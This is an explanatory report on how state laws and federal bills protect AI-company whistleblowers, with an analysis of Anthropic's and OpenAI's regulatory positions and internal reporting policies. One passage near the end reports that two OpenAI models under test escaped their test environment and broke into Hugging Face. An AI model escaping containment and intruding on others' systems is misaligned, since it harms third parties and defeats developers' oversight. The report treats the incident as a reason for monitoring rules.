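# Where AI companies stand on state and federal whistleblower and frontier AI rules

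## What state law and the federal bills give AI employees

In the laws discussed here, frontier developers are companies that train AI models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law regulating them. The largest developers must publish a framework describing how they find and limit the worst risks of their models, and must report serious incidents to the state. California and Illinois also protect whistleblowers, employees who report a danger or a breach of the law, from retaliation such as dismissal, demotion or a lawsuit. In Congress, members of both parties have proposed national rules on the same subjects. Some of these proposals involve preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. AI companies, their investors and their trade associations have taken positions on who should make the rules, and those positions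 are hard to judge without knowing what each text would give an employee.

### Dangers that break no law

California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees in every industry who tell a government agency or a superior about something they have reasonable cause to believe violates the law. But an AI researcher often has no violation to report. For example, she may be right that a model in training could help someone make a pathogen, even if no one has done anything illegal.

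*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) traces the dispute to 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, which put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and the law played little part in its decision. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

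Legislators can fill this gap in two ways, and California did some of each. One is to protect reports of serious danger whether or not anyone has broken a law, which leaves employees and later courts to judge how likely an unprecedented harm is. The other is to make safety practices legal duties, so that ignoring them is a violation ordinary whistleblower law already covers.

### SB 53

The California Legislature narrowed *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, through amendments in September 2025 before passing it, and the governor signed it on 29 September. Its first part requires a large frontier developer, one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The developer may not make materially false statements about its compliance. Frontier developers of any size must report critical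 safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek.

The whistleblower provisions are in a separate chapter, sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code. They centre on the covered employee, someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." A developer may not retaliate against a covered employee, or use a contract or policy to silence one, over two kinds of report:

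- that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk;
- that the developer has violated the transparency duties in the first part of the act.

Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

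The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, criticises this definition in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. An employee would have to estimate a death toll before knowing whether the law protects her. Several hundred deaths at different times and places might not count as a single incident, and a human-directed cyberattack of any size falls outside the definition.

A covered employee must report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The act does not expressly protect disclosure to the press or the public, even in an emergency.

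Large developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The developer must send the employee who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those a report accuses. LawAI points out that an employee may use the channel in "good faith", but the ban on retaliation applies only if the employee had "reasonable cause to believe" what they reported. Someone with an honest but thinly supported worry could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity, and have no claim under the new chapter. The act also doesn't expressly forbid a company from trying to identify the author of an anonymous report.

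For a company with half a billion dollars in revenue, a whistleblower's lawsuit under SB 53 is a larger threat than the state's fine for retaliation. In January 2026, as Sayidali and colleagues recount, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, and rules on the burden of proof exist for such cases. Under SB 53, an employee only has to show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in what happened to her. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. A court can award attorney's fees to an employee who wins, and can order temporary relief during the case that is not stayed pending appeal. The state's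 penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which LawAI contrasts with the $1 million maximum for breaches of the transparency duties.

### All employees, or only covered ones?

Accounts of SB 53 disagree on whether employees outside the covered group have any protection. The legislative counsel's digest and section 1107.1(a), the main prohibition, mention only covered employees. But section 1107.1(j)(1) leaves section 1102.5, the general statute, in full force and expressly keeps the right of "employees who are not covered employees" to report breaches of the act. Because SB 53 made the framework binding, breaking it is now a violation of California law, which any employee may report.

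LawAI also reads the text as protecting all employees who report a violation, but only covered employees who report a catastrophic risk that involves no violation. Other employees can also rely on the reversed burden of proof, which they already had under the Labor Code. However, developers don't have to let them use the anonymous channel or give them the yearly or posted notice of rights that covered employees must receive.

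It is still unclear which employees the act covers. LawAI points out that theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can be a critical safety incident, so the covered group might include everyone who works on information security. It might equally be limited to the few people on a safety team who handle catastrophic risk. One argument for a narrow group is that those people are the best placed to judge such risks. The act does not cover contractors, although companies often hire them to test models for dangerous abilities.

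New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower chapter and relies on the state's existing labor law. According to LawAI, that law covers contractors and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and significant harm to even one person can be enough. New Yorkers may therefore be free to report dangers that Californians could not, but they lack the anonymous channel in California's SB 53. Illinois stayed closer to California. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes Illinois's SB 315 as also requiring notice of rights and an anonymous internal process. The law firm Morrison Foerster reported in July 2026 that the governor had signed the bill that month.

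### Three federal texts

The oldest proposal in Congress deals only with whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Judiciary Committee, and five co-sponsors from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), S. 1792, on 15 May 2025. Its ban on retaliation covers current and former employees and independent contractors. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a guide to the bill, identifies two protected subjects. An "AI security vulnerability" is a lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI. An "AI violation" is a breach of federal law in building or deploying AI, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The second half of that definition matters most because it covers lawful but dangerous conduct without SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties. Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower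 Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that a whistleblower need not prove that anyone broke the law. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, wants to add temporary court orders, protection for going public when other routes fail, and a ban on agreements that gag employees.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Section 113 would cover current and former employees and contractors, and let them report to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress or their own superiors. A worker who wins a case under the section would get her job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first.

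Section 113, however, defines "AI violation" more narrowly than S. 1792. The term means a violation of federal law or regulation related to AI, and the definition omits S. 1792's language about dangers. A cross-reference may restore some of that coverage, since the section also protects disclosures "under paragraphs (8) and (9)" of 5 U.S.C. 2302(b). Paragraph (8) lets federal employees report, among other things, a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It is uncertain whether a court would apply this civil-service rule to a private company's employees. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the section simply as protection for reporting violations of federal AI laws.

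Obernolte and Trahan then introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, on 23 July. Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents it as part of the broader framework of the June draft. The bill keeps the draft's frameworks, audits and incident reports and adds emergency powers to suspend a dangerous model. OpenAI has since supported parts of it. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* has no entry on whistleblowers, and none of the bill's nine sections forbids retaliation. Section 4(g) lets any member of the public confidentially report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department. An employee could use it, but nothing in the bill would stop her employer from firing her for doing so. The sponsors may be leaving that protection to the AI Whistleblower Protection Act,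 since Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* (2025) names Obernolte as the lead sponsor of the House version, H.R. 3460.

None of the federal proposals had moved far by the autumn of 2026. S. 1792 was still in the Senate's Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee in July, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The June text is a discussion draft without a bill number. LegiScan's *US HB9925* shows the FRONTIER Act pending in September before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with no action since its referral on 23 July. In September, LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reported that Senator Amy Klobuchar, a co-sponsor of S. 1792, was negotiating a separate AI safety bill with the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune. As of December, little time is left, because the 119th Congress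 ends on 3 January 2027 and any bill it has not passed by then lapses.

### The engineer and the missing duty

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco works on computing infrastructure for a large frontier developer. The company has promised in its published framework to test for biological-weapons risk before every release. She discovers that the company skipped the test for its latest model. She is not on the safety team and is probably not a covered employee.

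SB 53 requires the company to follow its framework, so skipping the test violated state law. Section 1102.5 protects the employee if she reports the violation to the Attorney General. She does not have to show that the model is dangerous.

Despite its breadth, S. 1792 would offer limited help to an employee who reports that her company skipped a test required by its own framework. The bill creates no duty to follow a framework, so she would have to point to another federal law the company had broken or present the skipped test as a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. The second claim might succeed if earlier tests had given worrying results, but it would be weaker if the model's capabilities were unknown because nobody had tested them.

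Section 121, the June draft's preemption clause, would bar states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, and its definition of development includes deciding before release whether a model meets safety thresholds. The skipped test clearly falls within that definition, but a broken promise about monitoring after release might not, because the draft leaves states free to regulate what happens after deployment. The bar would apply from enactment, while Section 111, which contains the matching federal duty to publish and follow a framework, gives companies up to a year to comply.

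During that year, section 113 would protect the engineer for reporting a violation of federal AI law, and section 1102.5 would survive as a law of general application. But California could no longer enforce its framework duty, and the federal one would not yet bind her employer. She would have no violation to report unless she could rely on the uncertain cross-reference to dangers or show that the company had also broken some general law, for instance by deceiving its customers. A coalition of whistleblower groups warned in December 2025, before either House text existed, that preemption can leave a whistleblower's right in place while removing the duty whose breach she would report.

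After the first year, the draft would serve her well because it would provide a federal duty, a federal right and better remedies than California's. The federal duty and the preemption would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them, but Section 113 has no expiry date.

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, third-party audits, or incident reporting. Trahan's office says the section is aimed at SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. SB 53's duty to publish a framework is plainly about disclosure, but its duty to comply with one arguably is not, so California could argue that the compliance duty survives. If a court disagreed, the engineer would face the same gap as under the June draft, because the federal framework duty again begins up to a year after enactment.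 Retaliation is not among the three areas, so SB 53's ban on it would probably stand. But for covered employees, the part of that ban about violations refers only to California's transparency chapter, and little of that chapter would still be enforceable.

Once the federal duty took effect, the company could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for skipping the test, but the engineer would still have no federal protection for reporting it. She would have to rely on section 1102.5, which covers violations of both federal and state law. A colleague in the same job in another state would have whatever protection that state's general law offered.

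Neither House text sets a federal floor, a national minimum that leaves states free to require more. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that both are much narrower than the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill in July 2025. The gap in the engineer's case arises mainly because preemption would start before the federal duty does, and drafters could close it by delaying preemption until that duty begins. They could also restore S. 1792's protection for reports of danger, which would help her if the skipped test had left evidence of a real hazard.

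## Anthropic's support for SB 53 and its preference for federal law

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, became the first large AI developer to back SB 53 on 8 September 2025. The legislature's deadline was less than a week away, and large business and technology groups still opposed the bill, KQED reported that day. Anthropic has consistently said it would prefer a federal law, but since 2025 it has set stricter conditions for accepting one that overrides state laws and has proposed broader protection for whistleblowers.

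### The endorsement

In the post announcing its support for SB 53, Anthropic (2025) said it would rather have federal rules for frontier AI safety than a "patchwork of state regulations," the industry's term for differing state laws that a company must obey at the same time. But it said AI was advancing too fast to wait for the federal government to agree, so it asked California to pass the bill.

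Anthropic also preferred SB 53's reliance on disclosure to the approach of SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. In its post, Anthropic criticized the earlier bill's "prescriptive technical mandates." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told KQED that the company had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 because the field was moving so fast that the precise tests it required would soon be out of date.

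The post's other main argument is that SB 53 would bind all the large developers to safety practices that are now voluntary, and that a company could otherwise drop under pressure from rivals. Anthropic says it already publishes a safety framework and detailed reports on its models, and that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft have adopted similar approaches.

Anthropic's conduct has since given this argument some support. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in the February 2026 rewrite, arguing that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of AI development. SB 53 allowed this change because it requires a developer to follow its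 published framework but lets the developer decide what to promise.

### Whistleblowers in the endorsement

In its post, Anthropic lists whistleblower protection as one of five things SB 53 would achieve. It calls the protections "clear" and says they cover violations of the act as well as specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risk. Anthropic accurately describes what an employee may report but doesn't specify which employees may report it.

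The legislature had just narrowed the bill's whistleblower protections. Early drafts protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. The San Francisco Public Press compared versions of the bill and found that amendments made between 2 and 5 September limited the new protections to employees responsible for critical safety risks. Anthropic published its endorsement three days after the last of these amendments. It asked for three improvements, none of which concerned whistleblowers: a better way than computing power alone to decide which models to regulate, more detail from developers about their tests, and authority for regulators to update the rules.

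The timing does not show that Anthropic sought the narrower wording. Wiener's spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press only that the company had provided "technical assistance" and later supported the law publicly. The senator's office said it could not answer questions about who had been involved in the late changes. Anthropic was, however, willing to endorse the bill with the narrower protection. Even in that form, SB 53 gave whistleblowers more than Anthropic had proposed two months earlier.

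### From a ban on lying to a ban on retaliation

Anthropic made that earlier proposal in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025). It would have required the largest developers to publish a safety framework, certify that they were complying with it, and release a summary of their tests with each model. Its only measure for whistleblowers was to make it illegal for a company to lie about complying with its framework, which would have given employees a violation to report under existing whistleblower laws.

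The proposal would help an engineer who discovers that her company skipped a promised test but certified its compliance anyway, because she could report the false certification. Her case would be weaker if the company had made an honest mistake, since Anthropic wanted enforcement to focus on "purposeful misconduct." The proposal would not help a researcher worried about a danger the framework didn't mention. Because the proposal relied on existing protections, an employee's position would still depend heavily on the state she worked in.

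In December 2025, Anthropic published the framework that SB 53 requires. In the accompanying post, it restated its proposal for Congress and added a direct ban on retaliation, saying it should be illegal for a lab to lie about its compliance or to "punish employees who raise concerns about violations." The proposal still protected employees only when their concerns were about violations.

Anthropic published the fullest version of its proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework*, on 10 June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The framework proposes that large developers maintain anonymous internal channels through which employees and contractors can report compliance concerns or "activities that pose serious public safety risks." The law would prohibit retaliation against anyone who reports in good faith to a designated government agency, federal authorities or "other appropriate recipients." It would also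 prohibit contracts that restrict such reports. Existing federal and state protections would continue to apply.

Anthropic's proposal is broader than SB 53 on several points. It includes contractors, whom the September amendments removed from SB 53. It requires good faith, which is an easier standard to meet than SB 53's reasonable cause, and a serious public safety risk need not involve 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. But the proposal covers only frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual research spending, while SB 53's ban on retaliation applies to frontier developers of any size.

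The clause is also only a paragraph long. It doesn't specify whether an employee could sue, what she could recover or who would bear the burden of proof. It leaves open whether a complaint to her own manager would count as a report to an appropriate recipient. A bill could follow Anthropic's outline and still give a dismissed employee less practical help than SB 53, which shifts much of the burden of proof to the employer and lets her recover attorney's fees.

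Anthropic gave the framework's whistleblower clause little publicity. The company's summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, covers testing, outside evaluation, security and enforcement but omits the clause. Amodei's essay of the same title, published the same day, does not discuss whistleblowers either.

### When Congress may override the states

Anthropic's position on preemption was less definite in 2025. Amodei wrote an op-ed that year against the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, he suggested that states adopt narrow disclosure rules that would defer to a future federal framework, which could then preempt them. The July proposal did not address preemption. The December post called for a federal standard "to ensure consistency across the country" without saying what should happen to state laws.

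By June 2026 President Trump was urging Congress to pass a law that would supersede state AI rules, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* opposed preempting state law unless Congress enacted a regime that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework." Even then, Anthropic wrote, preemption should cover only the specific functions Congress has chosen to take over, such as testing models for catastrophic risk or licensing the evaluators who do it. Anthropic also wanted courts to resolve ambiguities in favour of the states, and it did not want compliance with the federal rules to give companies immunity under state law.

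These conditions would help whistleblowers considerably. Under the framework, federal law should not be read to preempt state statutory claims outside the functions Congress has taken over, so an employee could still sue for retaliation under California's general statute. The conditions would also be hard for Congress to meet. The FRONTIER Act, which followed six weeks later, contains no ban on retaliation. If whistleblower protection counts among the framework's strongest measures, that omission alone means the bill fails Anthropic's conditions. This conclusion rests on the framework's wording, and Anthropic may judge the bill as a whole differently.

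But the framework would allow preemption once Congress "enacts" a strong enough law, and it does not say that state duties should last until the federal ones take effect. An employee could therefore face a period when neither set of duties applies, as under the House texts.

Anthropic also came to support stricter requirements for developers. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that disclosure was the right approach while the risks were unclear, but that the evidence now justifies binding rules like those for aircraft. Under his proposal, qualified third parties would test the most powerful models, and the government could block the release of a dangerous one. He adds that even stricter rules may be needed if AI comes to threaten humanity as a whole. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology contrasts Amodei's proposal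 with a blueprint OpenAI published eight days earlier, under which the federal evaluator could not block a release.

Amodei says in the essay that Anthropic helped pass New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as well as SB 53. He does not discuss preemption there, but the company's summary says it should be "surgical" and leave states free to regulate matters such as child safety and consumer protection.

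### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic in a post on X of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." The charge is that Anthropic, an established company, is shaping the rules to suit itself at the expense of smaller rivals that can less easily afford to comply.

Amodei had answered a similar worry when Anthropic endorsed SB 53. He told KQED that the company did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition," and praised the bill for distinguishing between large and small companies. He also said Anthropic had done its safety testing while staying profitable and growing quickly, so other large companies could do the same.

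This is a good answer for start-ups far from the thresholds, but it is less convincing for a company about to cross them. Khan describes the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint as a "tollbooth" at the entrance to the frontier, and Anthropic's proposal would create one too. A young company that spent over $1 billion a year on research would have to hire an independent evaluator even if it had almost no revenue.

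However, the June framework would put heavy burdens on Anthropic itself. The government could block its releases, and fines would rise with its worldwide revenue. Anthropic may well benefit from rules that resemble its existing practices, as its own argument about competition implies. But that benefit doesn't settle whether the risks are serious enough to justify the rules.

### How Anthropic handles its own employees' concerns

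Anthropic had not published a whistleblower policy when it endorsed SB 53. It still had not published one in November 2025, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), part of the non-profit's assessment of AI companies. In a survey for the institute, Anthropic had described its internal policy, which included protection for people who report outside the company, and said it planned to publish more soon.

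In December, Anthropic released a policy on reporting breaches of the RSP and on retaliation. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) notes that Anthropic was the second major AI company to publish one, after OpenAI, and the first to do so without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. AIWI calls the policy partial because it covers only suspected breaches of the RSP. Anthropic dealt with misconduct and other violations of law in internal policies that it had not made public.

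Anthropic's employees have three main channels for safety concerns, according to the July 2026 edition of its Transparency Hub, where the company reports on its voluntary commitments. They are an emergency system for harmful uses of Anthropic's products, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for potential breaches of the RSP. AIWI reports that the anonymous channel runs on NAVEX, a commercial reporting tool. In March 2026 Anthropic posted an update that added reporting channels and gave employees a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

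Version 3.4 of the RSP, effective from 8 July 2026, sets out what should happen to a report. Under it, Anthropic promises to:

- accept anonymous or signed reports, and let staff choose between the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, and at least one executive who does not report to that officer;
- send any complaint about the officer's own conduct to at least one member of the board;
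- investigate promptly, correct what it confirms, and document the findings;
- update the board every quarter on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones, and notify it promptly of any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk;
- protect the people who report from retaliation.

Under the RSP, Anthropic "may" also tell the public about a confirmed and serious breach, but it does not have to. The RSP also does not require Anthropic to tell the person who made a report about its outcome, whereas SB 53 requires monthly updates for covered employees who use the internal channel the law requires.

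The RSP also limits non-disparagement agreements, the kind of contract that Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign on leaving OpenAI. Anthropic says it will not impose any on employees, former employees or job candidates that could discourage them from publicly raising safety concerns about the company, or that stop them from revealing that the agreement exists. Because this covers public criticism, it goes further than SB 53, which does not expressly protect disclosures to the press. However, the commitment does not mention confidentiality agreements, which AI company employees, in their 2024 open letter, also blamed for keeping them silent. An employee could therefore be allowed to criticise Anthropic's safety record but not to reveal the supporting evidence.

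Anthropic states in its published policy that raising a concern about the RSP internally is legally protected, but AIWI could not tell which law it had in mind. The question matters because Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53 and kept the RSP as a voluntary policy that may go beyond what the law requires.

If an engineer at Anthropic discovers that the company skipped a test it promised in its compliance framework, the company has violated California law, and the state's general whistleblower statute protects her when she reports it. If the promise appears only in the RSP, breaking it alone is probably not a violation. She would then have to rely mainly on Anthropic's own promise not to retaliate, unless the company had also misled the public or she was a covered employee with evidence of a catastrophic danger. The two documents overlap a good deal,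 so many failures would breach both. She would be least protected when reporting a breach of a commitment that goes beyond what the law requires.

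## OpenAI's letter to Governor Newsom and its later change of position

On 11 August 2025, four weeks before Anthropic endorsed SB 53, OpenAI sent Governor Newsom a proposal that could have excused OpenAI from most of the bill. A year later, it was asking California to make the law stricter. OpenAI now also wants Congress to protect whistleblowers, but does not include whistleblower protections in its list of what state laws need.

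### Compliance by signature

In his letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2025), asked California to treat a frontier developer as compliant with state requirements once it had signed a parallel framework, such as the EU Code of Practice, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. The EU code is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. By a federal agency, he meant the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code and had already agreed to work with CAISI, so it stood to qualify almost at once. Lehane did not name SB 53, which was then before the legislature, or mention whistleblowers.

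The letter's main argument was that California would duplicate rules OpenAI was accepting elsewhere. This is partly right, since the code also requires a safety framework and reports of serious incidents. But SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, while the code requires this only when necessary for certain purposes.

Lehane also argued that federal and European bodies can run tests that a state cannot, because the tests need sensitive information and national security expertise. That is a good reason to leave testing to CAISI, but SB 53 doesn't ask California to test models. It requires companies to publish safety plans and follow them, and checking whether a company ran a promised test takes much less expertise than running it.

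The rest of the letter was mostly about costs and competition. Lehane asked the state to exempt small developers, though the bill's main duties already applied only to companies with large revenues. He also warned against repeating the California Environmental Quality Act, which OpenAI (2025) blamed in a post the next day for making housing much harder to build. Finally, he expected Chinese companies to ignore state laws while their American rivals struggled with inconsistent ones. This is a better argument against many conflicting state laws than against a single law requiring documents much like those OpenAI already published.

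Critics' main objection was that, under Lehane's proposal, a company could sign the EU code, break it, and still count as compliant in California. European officials would decide whether to act, and California could do nothing if they didn't. A CAISI agreement would be an even weaker substitute, because the company can withdraw from it and CAISI cannot make the company act on its test findings.

California could have addressed the concern about duplication by accepting compliance with an equivalent standard instead of a signature. SB 53 as passed does this for incident reports by letting the state's Office of Emergency Services accept a federal standard in place of its own rules. A developer that chooses the federal standard and fails to meet it violates state law.

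In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models capable of long-range autonomy, which its tests had not found in this one. It also said it had no definitive way to measure that ability and relied on proxies. Whichever side is right, under the 2025 proposal California would have treated OpenAI as compliant because of its signature, without examining the tests.

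### What a signature would do for the engineer

The San Francisco engineer can sue under section 1102.5 if her company punishes her for reporting the skipped biological-weapons test, because skipping it violated SB 53. Lehane's proposal would not have repealed section 1102.5, but it would probably have left her little to base a claim on. If her employer counted as compliant because it had signed the EU code, the skipped test would probably no longer violate California law. Even if the company broke the code, she could not rely on that, because section 1102.5 covers violations of state and federal rules, not European ones.

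The proposal might also have affected SB 53's ban on retaliation. Lehane wrote of compliance with "state requirements" without saying which ones. Under a literal reading, a company could fire a safety researcher for reporting a catastrophic danger and then cite its signature as proof of compliance. A court might well reject that reading, and legislators could have added a sentence to rule it out. But the stakes for employees were higher in August 2025 than a month later, because the August version of the bill still protected all employees and contractors.

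The safety and security chapter of the EU code gives examples of a healthy risk culture, such as telling staff every year about the company's whistleblower policy and not retaliating against workers who give authorities information about systemic risks. These protections don't depend on a violation of law, so they could help an employee worried about a danger that is still legal. But they are only examples of how a company can meet a voluntary commitment, and they give a worker no claim in a California court. EU whistleblower law creates enforceable rights, but it works through the national laws of the member states and would be of little use to someone employed in San Francisco.

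CAISI's agreements offer an employee even less, because they cover model testing between a company and an agency, and she is not a party to them. A company's signature on either kind of document could not replace her right to sue.

### Reverse federalism

By June 2026 OpenAI was praising the laws it had wanted to make optional. In its blueprint for a federal framework, published on 2 June, it proposed that Congress build on SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Under this approach, which OpenAI calls reverse federalism, states pass matching laws and Congress later adopts them as a national standard.

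The idea resembles the 2025 letter more than the change of tone suggests. OpenAI wanted a single set of rules in both cases, and Lehane had already wanted California to create a model for other states. But OpenAI now accepted California's duties as part of that model, whereas it had previously asked the state to accept a signed commitment instead.

The blueprint lists whistleblower protection as one of seven minimum requirements for a federal law. OpenAI wants the law to protect employees from retaliation for reporting "credible concerns" about severe risks, safety failures, critical safety incidents or breaches of the law. The protection would cover reports to company leaders, regulators or "other appropriate authorities."

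This would protect more people than SB 53's chapter on covered employees, and the severe risk or safety failure they report would not have to break a law or threaten 50 casualties. The engineer's report of the skipped test would qualify. But OpenAI did not mention contractors, former employees or anonymous channels, or say what a dismissed employee could recover. A court might also read "credible" as requiring more evidence than the good-faith standard Anthropic proposed eight days later.

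OpenAI wants Congress to preempt state laws that "seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks" once this federal framework is in place. Its proposal is broader than Anthropic's, which would displace states only from the specific functions Congress takes over. SB 53's ban on retaliation protects reports about catastrophic risk, so a company could argue that the ban regulates the same risks and should be preempted with the rest of the act. Employees would lose little if Congress also passed the protection OpenAI described, but if Congress passed the preemption without it, safety staff in California would be less protected than they are now.

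In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the document but worried about trading state laws for federal ones. He argued that the state laws are already compromises, and that Congress could weaken them further, fail to enforce the result, and never return to the subject. He could accept preemption of state provisions that duplicate federal ones, but thought modest transparency rules did not justify giving up every state law on frontier risk. He also wanted the political groups OpenAI supports to take the same position. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has funded Leading the Future, a political group active on AI regulation.

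OpenAI was more specific about state laws on 15 July, when Lehane (2026) named three core elements for them in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*: a safety framework with published risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He did not include whistleblower protection, although SB 53 and SB 315 both provide it. Later in the same post, he listed it among the requirements Congress should impose.

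Lehane urged states not to go much beyond the core elements. He acknowledged that legislators often add provisions to win votes, but warned of "policy creep" and a patchwork of laws. He did not say that whistleblower protection was one of these additions, so the post is not evidence that OpenAI opposes it in state law. But a state that adopted only the core elements would create new duties without any new protection for employees who report violations. California's general whistleblower statute would already provide much of that protection, while employees in states with weaker employment law would depend on Congress for it.

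### OpenAI asks for a stricter SB 53

In July 2026 two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure rules. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that in August OpenAI asked the state to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development. It made the request in a LinkedIn post that called SB 53 an "important foundation for frontier AI safety," according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

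A duty to monitor would help whistleblowers, even though these changes were not about them. An employee who saw her company neglect that duty could report a violation without having to show that a catastrophe was likely. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reported that OpenAI employees had written in emails that they worried the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing.

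Lehane (2026) wrote on 9 September, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53. That is true of the period after the bill became law, but misleading about 2025. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI lobbied against the bill that year, and The Next Web says the company did not support it until Newsom had signed it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, welcomed OpenAI's request for stronger rules but found its claim of support "a little funny" after seeing how the company behaved at the time.

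Lehane endorsed four other California bills in the September post. He said OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them and had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. He gave no separate reason for the change on SB 53. The same explanation may apply, and the Hugging Face incident makes it more believable. But supporting SB 53 also had fewer drawbacks for OpenAI than before, because the company already had to obey it and a national law based on it would spare the company from having to follow different rules in other states.

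Six days later Lehane expressed support for parts of the FRONTIER Act, the House bill that requires audits but does not ban retaliation. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* called this the first time the company had backed a federal mandate for outside assessment of AI developers, though OpenAI's June blueprint had already proposed one. Lehane did not mention whistleblowers in his 9 September post, even when summarizing the blueprint. He wrote that Congress should not let the perfect become the enemy of the good, which leaves open whether OpenAI would accept a final law without the protection it had asked for in June.

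### Would stricter rules favour OpenAI?

Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the monitoring OpenAI proposed could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies. Newer developers would have to pay for staff, technology and review committees that OpenAI already has. OpenAI itself said its new safeguards had come at "great cost" and delayed its research. In its August 2025 post, it had also argued that large firms can absorb compliance costs that young ones often cannot.

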